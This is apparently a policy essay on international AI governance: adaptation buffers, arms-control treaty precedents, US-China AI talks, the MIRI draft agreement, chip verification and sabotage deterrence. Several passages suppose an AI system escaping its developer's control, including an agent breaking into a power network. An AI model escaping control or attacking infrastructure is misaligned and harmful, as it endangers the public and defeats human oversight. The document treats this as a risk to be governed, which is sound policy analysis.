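Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, bases a policy on this distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks trying to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands indefinitely is hopeless. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a plot of land. She argues that governments should instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to everyone else. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already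 argued that restricting who gets a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also reduce the harm it does once it has spread.

Toner supports some restrictions that cause modest delays, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, because they give defenders more time to prepare. Better forecasts also give defenders more time, by letting them start before the capability arrives.

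The delay helps defenders most with software, because a flaw that a company fixes with help from the strongest model stays fixed when weaker models spread. Even a few months can do lasting good if the hospitals and water companies that run the software install the fixes. But a state that can download an open model four to seven months behind the frontier doesn't have to train its own, so defenders have only as long as the state's quickest route takes.

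Biological weapons are harder to prepare for. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building factories that can make vaccines quickly, but most of this would take longer than a few months. Having the better model may not help much either, because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. Some of the relevant tools also need hardly any compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in about three days. Similar tools could help someone design a weapon, and no export control would delay a state that wanted to train such a tool.

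The buffer may not help at all with loss of control, which Toner says her argument does not cover. It helps only if the first developer can hold a dangerous capability safely while everyone else prepares. If the first system to become uncontrollable escapes from the laboratory that built it, the disaster comes at the start of the buffer, probably in a country with plenty of chips. A chip shortage in a hostile state would still remove one place where this could happen. It would also give researchers more time to learn how to control such systems, if the leading developers held back in the meantime.

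### Know-how and running costs

The formula assumes that the state learns of every improvement at once. If improvements reach it *L* years late, the wait grows by *L*. Leading developers have become secretive. OpenAI described in some detail how it built GPT-2 but published almost no such information about GPT-4, and Pilz and colleagues say that this kind of knowledge now spreads mainly through leaks, parallel discoveries and employees who change companies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. These obstacles would hold back North Korea much more than China, which already has such researchers and whose companies publish many of their methods.

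AI systems that do research would weaken this constraint. They could also raise *g*, which would make every wait shorter than the table shows. Epoch AI thinks the size of that effect is unclear, because some improvements may help only on larger computers.

The formula also covers only training. A state needs few chips to run a finished model for advice on a weapon, or as a team of automated hackers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites research in which language models wrote working cyber exploits for about $24 each. A state that wants to run millions of copies in its army needs far more chips, so a shortage would keep limiting it long after training. Export controls therefore do more to keep a state from gaining decisive military power than to keep it from causing mass casualties.

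Any limit that a law or treaty sets in FLOP also weakens as compute requirements fall. Scher and colleagues propose to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At *g* = 6, a run just under that limit in two years would produce a model that takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes that more actors can then break the agreement, using sites that are harder to find. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or, as Scher and colleagues also propose, restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training.

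## Treaties and the states that stay outside or cheat

Export controls can keep chips from a hostile state, but they do not bind the state itself. A treaty does, if the state joins. China could promise the United States that it would limit its own training runs, including its army's, which no US or EU law can make it do.

Governments usually carry out a treaty by passing laws at home. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law requiring American companies to follow it. An AI treaty could oblige China to do the same for AI companies like Moonshot and Z.ai, which American law can't control. Members could also enforce the rules together. China is now the main target of American chip controls, but as a member it would help apply similar controls to countries that stayed out.

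A treaty can also reduce the incentive to race. Suppose a leader thinks superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If a rival will build it anyway, holding back does little for the leader's safety and gives the rival the benefits in the other 90 percent of cases. If the rival will hold back too, holding back removes the risk. The same leader might race without a treaty but hold back under one, provided each side can check that the other is complying.

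### How long treaties take to bind

The objection about delay also applies to treaties. States first negotiate a text and sign it. Most then have to ratify it, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Lag in months | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 2 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union |
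| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 | The same three and 40 others |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 35 | The same three and 19 others |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 51 | Any 65 states, then a 180-day wait |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | More than 360 | 44 named states |

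If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, a lag like the NPT's 20 months between signing and entry into force allows five doublings. Negotiation adds to the delay. Scher and colleagues note that the START nuclear arms treaty took nine years of intermittent talks before the superpowers signed it in 1991, and it did not enter into force until 1994. A treaty also doesn't bind states until they join, and China and France stayed out of the NPT until 1992.

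The number of ratifications a treaty needs greatly affects how soon it takes effect. The 1963 treaty needed only three and took effect in two months. The 1996 treaty can't take effect until 44 particular states have all ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified. An AI treaty that needed only those two countries could take effect quickly if both governments wanted it.

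Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while deciding whether to ratify it. If China and the United States signed a treaty limiting AI training runs, rushing to finish a huge run before ratification would arguably break this duty. But the article does not define which acts defeat a treaty's purpose, and a state can end the duty by announcing that it won't join. The United States did this in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

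Article 25 is more useful because it lets states agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it agreed to apply the treaty immediately instead of waiting the usual thirty days. An AI treaty could likewise impose its training limit on the day states sign it and leave slower tasks, such as registering chips, until later.

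Provisional application removes the lag only for states that want to comply. Syria did not give up all its chemical weapons, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the treaty's inspectorate found that it used sarin again in 2017.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature in April 1972. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

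In 1973 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. It secretly developed biological weapons alongside the army's own laboratories, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year but could not prove them.

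Western governments learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

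The Soviet government founded Biopreparat after signing the Biological Weapons Convention but before the treaty took effect. A shorter delay would hardly have helped, because the programme grew mostly after March 1975, when the treaty fully bound the Soviet Union. The treaty gave other members no way to find out about the programme. It also failed to reassure Soviet officials about the Americans, who had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the American programme had continued in secret.

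This is close to what Barrett fears about AI, since one side largely kept its promise while the other built up an arsenal. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It might have no comparable deterrent if a rival secretly built an AI system that gave the rival decisive military power.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985 and was then obliged to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It delayed the necessary agreement until January 1992. The inspectors soon found that their samples did not match what North Korea had declared about its plutonium, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to two more sites. North Korea responded on 12 March by giving the three months' notice the NPT requires for withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

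North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon under an October 1994 deal with the United States, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making weapons. The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, arguing that only one day remained of the notice it had given earlier. It tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006.

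The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb, but the country's first test came nearly 21 years after it joined. Inspectors caught its false declaration, and the deal that followed stopped plutonium production for eight years. It is hard to say how much of the rest of the delay came from the treaty and how much from technical difficulty.

The exit clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a serious weakness. North Korea left with the reactor, the spent fuel and the expertise it had built up as a member. A state that left an AI treaty could similarly keep its data centres, and could probably misuse them much faster, because chips running permitted software could be switched to a forbidden training run within a day.

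### States that gave up or never started

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan each explored or started a weapons programme, then stopped. Canada helped with the Manhattan Project but never built its own bomb.

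The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was only part of the reason South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa gave up their nuclear weapons programmes. The United States protected South Korea and put heavy pressure on both South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa's government disarmed as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. But the NPT let such states show their neighbours that they had stopped, because inspectors could check. Later events may have made other governments less willing to follow. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader eight years later. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

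Whether a record like the NPT's, with nine nuclear states, would be good enough for AI also depends on the danger. A treaty that kept most countries from building AI for biological weapons would make the world much safer even if a few cheated, but with superintelligence that nobody can control, one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept this. They credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but point out that India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining and that North Korea built them after leaving. They therefore want stricter terms for AI.

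### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

No treaty limits the development of advanced AI, and the United States and China have only begun to discuss its dangers. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the Trump administration's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

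Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. Trump and Xi then agreed at a summit in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. If an AI agent escaped an American company's control and broke into a Chinese power network, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026) observes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announcement did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

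Chinese negotiators hoped to settle some of this in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three possible subjects for the talks: a shared scale of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider discussion that would include other countries. The reporting rules would cover deadlines, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that the channel was still not working in mid-November. The two sides were relying on direct contact between senior officials.

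Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks records this understanding. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, but it reports no specific military promise from him.

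Even if both presidents meant the same thing, it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation and let software choose each target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises this question and notes that neither side has published any rules. Neither has said how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is therefore weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention, which was at least a written and binding promise. It also does not limit how powerful a system either country may build.

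The next round of AI talks was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Three days earlier, Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Abiri, the law professor who disputes that regulation makes a country less secure, proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that the talks took place or that either side cancelled them.

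Before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The summit brought no major breakthrough, and China was threatening countermeasures against the new American limits on remote access to chips (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Still, a working channel would give officials practice in exchanging sensitive information about AI, which they would need for any stronger agreement.

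### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a far more ambitious agreement. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which the drafters think could take decades. The United States and China would have to join first. They would form an Executive Council to oversee a technical body that runs inspections and updates the rules. Other countries could join at any time.

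Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Taiwan also matters because it makes most AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying an existing nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but says it follows the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors.

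The main limits depend on compute:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

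Older models have a separate limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Some of these have open weights, so nobody can recall them, but a government can still try to stop anyone from improving them substantially.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On optimistic assumptions about their efficiency, they could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A state that hid a few small groups of chips therefore couldn't train a large model quickly unless it found a way to link them. The limit would also affect the use of existing models. Kimi K3 needs about 35 chips, so anyone running it would have to use a monitored facility.

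Members would have 120 days after the treaty entered into force to find their larger groups of chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. AI's time horizon doubles in about that time at the faster rate. Members would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The technical body could tighten the training limits at once if delay was dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This power is sensible because a fixed limit weakens as methods improve.

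The Executive Council may be a weak point because it must approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, which seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centres. The Soviet Union's veto gave it the same protection in the Security Council. The draft lets each country rely heavily on its own intelligence, which is meant to make up for this weakness.

### Non-members, researchers and withdrawal

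Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips, no machines for making them and no remote access to members' data centres. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the chips these countries already have to wear out or become obsolete. Members could also refuse to buy AI services from non-members, so that a company could not gain an advantage by moving somewhere without rules. Countries that joined would get supervised access to computing power, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for inspections.

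Controlling chips would not be enough, because a few skilled people could take what they know to a country outside the treaty. Members would have to forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. An American who moved abroad to work on a forbidden project could face arrest, as someone who helped a foreign nuclear programme might. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum, and former AI developers could get paid work on safer research.

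This would reach much further than most national laws, but it would also make some ordinary computer science a crime. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the compute limits would not stay effective for long without such restrictions.

A member that wanted to leave the treaty would have to spend twelve months helping the others neutralise its large groups of chips and anything else that would help it build superintelligence. It would still face sanctions, sabotage or worse if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms are a response to North Korea's exit from the NPT, which left its nuclear assets intact. But a government that has decided to leave and build superintelligence may refuse to give anything up, and the twelve-month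 rule would then work only if the other members could force it to comply.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this agreement does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. They also list its drawbacks, including losing useful AI capabilities and giving up the American lead, which Speaker Johnson refuses to do.

### An NPT and an IAEA for AI

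A more moderate proposal would keep frontier development legal but regulated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would monitor whether countries had adequate rules for frontier developers. The agency could grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes. A Secure Chips Agreement would then allow only countries with certified rules to import the most advanced chips.

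The nuclear system divides the work similarly. The IAEA sends inspectors, while the NPT requires most members to admit them and bans those members from building weapons. Belfield argues that AI chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in making them have only one to three manufacturers, while each nuclear item on the main suppliers' list has between 6 and 59. The agreement would first register each chip under a unique number, then add random audits and on-chip security features.

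| | MIRI draft | Belfield's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Banned | Allowed under certified national rules |
| Who starts it | United States and China | Countries with AI safety institutes, mostly American allies |
| Chips for non-members | None, as far as members can prevent it | No advanced chips |
| Main danger addressed | Loss of control | Unsafe or insecure development and misuse |

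Belfield's proposal requires less of its members, so more states might accept it. It would also do less to prevent loss of control, because a certified company could still train a system that escapes. Its main reward, access to chips, works best on countries that have to import them. China might rely on Huawei instead, although Huawei's small output would leave it short of chips for years.

The reward would also require a large change in American policy. To stay ahead, Washington now restricts China's access to chips, but under the Secure Chips Agreement it would have to sell China the best chips if China regulated its developers properly. It cannot easily use chips both to keep its lead and to reward China. As long as the two governments keep export controls out of their AI talks, as they did in September, American negotiators cannot offer access to the best chips, which would give China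 the strongest reason to accept limits.

Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. The proposal also assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case for the proposal.

### Would a reckless state join?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team takes seriously the objection that a single careless project outside the treaty could undo everyone else's restraint. The reply in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, that leaders who understood the danger would not want to die, depends on the odds that those leaders believe in. Let *p* be the chance, in a leader's own opinion, that the project kills everyone. Let *G* be the value that the leader puts on success and *D* the loss from dying along with everyone else. If nobody else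 is going to build the system, the gamble looks worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *D*.

If the probability of the loss, *p*, is 0.95, success would have to be worth more than 19 times as much as the loss, and hardly anyone would take that risk. At *p* = 0.05, success only has to be worth more than a nineteenth of the loss. A dictator who otherwise expected to lose power might take that risk, and so might an elected leader who feared losing a war.

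MIRI's researchers and such a leader could both be rational and still reach opposite decisions, because they disagree about *p*. Experts disagree about it too, and Scher and colleagues say that many of them put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, well below the near-certainty on which the reply depends. President Trump probably does not expect AI to kill him. In Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to be careful", VOA reported.

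A leader who doubts the danger might still join a treaty for other reasons, such as access to chips, trade or limits on a stronger rival. States joined the NPT for similarly mixed motives. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* also argues that an alliance of major powers could deter an unconvinced leader by making clear that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. That might work against North Korea or Iran if Washington and Beijing both believed in the danger. If only one of them did, it would have to deter the other, which has nuclear weapons and a large AI industry.

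## Finding and stopping a secret programme in time

A treaty that threatens cheats with sabotage or force does little good if nobody notices the cheating until the forbidden model exists. Officials who work on nuclear weapons talk about breakout time, which is the time a state needs, once it decides to break a limit, to finish what the limit forbids. For a nuclear programme, that usually means producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI, it means finishing a trained model. Other governments can prevent this only if

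time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Detection time ends when governments are confident enough to act, which may be months after an analyst first becomes suspicious. Response time includes arguing about what to do, doing it, and waiting for it to work.

An example with invented numbers shows how governments can act too late. Suppose a state wants to carry out a forbidden training run on 10,000 chips. It needs a year to collect the chips and build a site, then two months for experiments and training. Other governments notice after nine months and take three more to stop it, so they succeed with two months to spare. If better methods let the state use a tenth of the chips, which it can collect in four months, it could finish in six months, before the other governments notice. If the state already has the chips in a data centre that inspectors visit, expelling the inspectors would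 alert other governments at once, but they would still need three months to stop it and it would need only two to finish.

| Invented case | Breakout time in months | Time to detect | Time to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New secret site, 10,000 chips | 14 | 9 | 3 | Two months to spare |
| New secret site, 1,000 chips | 6 | 9 | 3 | Six months too late |
| Inspected site, inspectors expelled | 2 | 0 | 3 | One month too late |

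After an expulsion, the response has to be faster. Better detection would not help, because everyone knows about the expulsion the same day. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include chips that work only with a current licence. If each licence lasted 30 days, the chips would stop working within a month of the expulsion, before the state could finish building the AI. This would work only if the state could not tamper with the chips, and it would not affect chips that the state made itself.

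### Checking the chips a state declares

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to confirm both that a state uses its declared chips as it claims and that it has no large undeclared stock. The paper describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
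|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip logs its own work for confidential checking | The chip has to resist tampering by the state that holds it |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Both sides have to trust the devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate how hard the chips worked and re-run samples of the declared work | Inspectors need a separate computer that both sides trust |
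| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get a protected way to report violations | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could start fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They treat satellite images as a supplement to all six layers.

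Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think that most of the verification technology needs years of development. But they point out that physical access to data centres can often replace it. Inspectors could start visiting immediately, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. One answer is compute accounting, in which a data centre records its work, inspectors verify the records, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed used in earlier examples, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, needs about 700,000 chip-hours. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 90 percent of the month's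 chip-hours, and for a larger share if the state could spread a run over several months.

Slowing the connections between chips might be simpler. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still send text to users, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, but not access to the operator's code.

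### Finding chips that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, whereas a state could spread a training run across several smaller sites. A registry would record each chip's owner and location, and inspectors could look for any that went missing. A country can start by requiring its own chip sellers and cloud companies to keep such records, long before any treaty exists.

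The current records have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but Epoch's survey of large data centres had located only about 15 percent of the chips. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, the data attribute 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Small companies are probably using most of those for ordinary work, but a million chips would fill a hundred clusters of the size in the first invented case.

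Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

Whether that is good enough depends on the limit a treaty sets. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. If H100s run at 40 percent of capacity, reaching those totals takes this long:

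| Ban starts at | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Satellites could provide much of the verification for a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, because a site too small for them to find reliably would need many years to break it. They are nearly useless for verifying the MIRI limit, because a site a tenth the size of the smallest they can reliably spot could break it in a month. MIRI chose a low limit as a precaution, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, but a lower limit makes a treaty harder to verify.

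Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones remain effective for longer, because inspectors already know where to look. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. After that, the hidden stock could not grow, although better methods would let a state do more with it.

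The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may do better. An agency may also do worse against a state that is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Human sources, which are unpredictable, matter most for small sites. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that thousands of people can keep a secret for well over a decade.

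### From sanctions to force

The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes escalating "protective actions" that members of its draft agreement could take against any state that makes a credible move towards superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined. Members would start with sanctions, move on to cyber operations against the project, and then seize or disable its hardware. In extreme cases they could destroy it, while trying to limit other harm. Members could also demand to inspect a suspicious site within 24 hours, although the draft seems to let Washington or Beijing veto the visit.

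Escalating gradually gives the other government a chance to back down, but every step that fails lengthens the response. North Korea has been under United Nations sanctions since 2006 and has continued to build nuclear weapons. If coalition members waited three months for sanctions to work and another three for cyber operations, they would miss the deadline in all the hypothetical cases. To act in time, they would have to agree beforehand when to skip the milder steps, and governments rarely like to make that commitment.

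### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would stop each other even without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dares to launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

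A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to sabotage the project, because the rival might lose control of the system or might keep control and dominate everyone else. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation that begins with spying and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They believe that the United States and China are already in roughly this position. If so, the threat of sabotage can restrain both countries without waiting for a treaty to be ratified or a law to take effect.

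The proponents of deterrence by sabotage intend it for superpowers. Against terrorists and small pariah states, which they consider less predictable, they rely mainly on keeping AI chips and model weights out of reach. Their argument for deterrence therefore applies more to China than to North Korea. Deterrence requires that rivals can detect a project, can damage it, will act before it is too late, and will not set off a war.

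### Can rivals see the project?

Large data centres are hard to miss, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax", so spies can probably learn a good deal. But a rival also needs to know what the AI system can do, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even the system's developers often can't predict this.

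Hendrycks suggests drawing one clear line at fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI objects that developers may approach this point gradually, giving AI a little more of the work each month, so a rival never has an obvious moment to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable signal to respond.

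Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have other reasons for leaving the grid alone. A vague red line also does little to speed up detection, because a government still has to decide whether someone has crossed it.

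Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The argument is not fully circular if spies can provide a rough picture first. But that picture might be wrong, and the state could then attack a data centre used only to answer customers' questions.

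### Can they damage it?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could sabotage the site during construction.

MIRI also objects that sabotage delays a project without ending it. Developers monitor training closely and save copies of the weights, so they can return to the last good copy after an attack. Their chips may also be spread across many buildings with different operators. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, where players act out an AI race, the American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other and both continue more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

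Critics at RAND have added that a determined state has almost nothing to lose by ignoring the threat, because it ends up in much the same position whether it gives up a project or loses it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it deters nobody. A state that wants to protect its project has to spend money and time that it could have spent on research. If it refuses all inspection and fortifies its data centres, it also reveals what it is planning. They see MAIM as a way to give governments some years to build something more stable, and sabotage that only delays a project could be enough for that.

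### Will they act before it is too late?

The dispute over automated research is about breakout time, which is how long a secret programme would need to build dangerous AI. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, a rival could respond in time only with an attack it had already prepared and could launch at the first sign of a breakout.

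Both views assume that the rival wants to act. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, suggests that China might not. Its leaders could let the Americans develop the technology first, steal what they can, and expect to put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence.

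Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence and cyber agencies need little encouragement, because spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology is already their job. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect attitudes to change as the stakes become clear, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But preparing an attack is much easier than ordering one, and a government that still hopes to catch up has a good reason to wait.

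### Will it start a war?

China could hardly bomb a data centre in Texas without risking American retaliation. MIRI thinks this danger is inherent in the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage. If sabotage only slows a project, a government that wants to deter a determined rival has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

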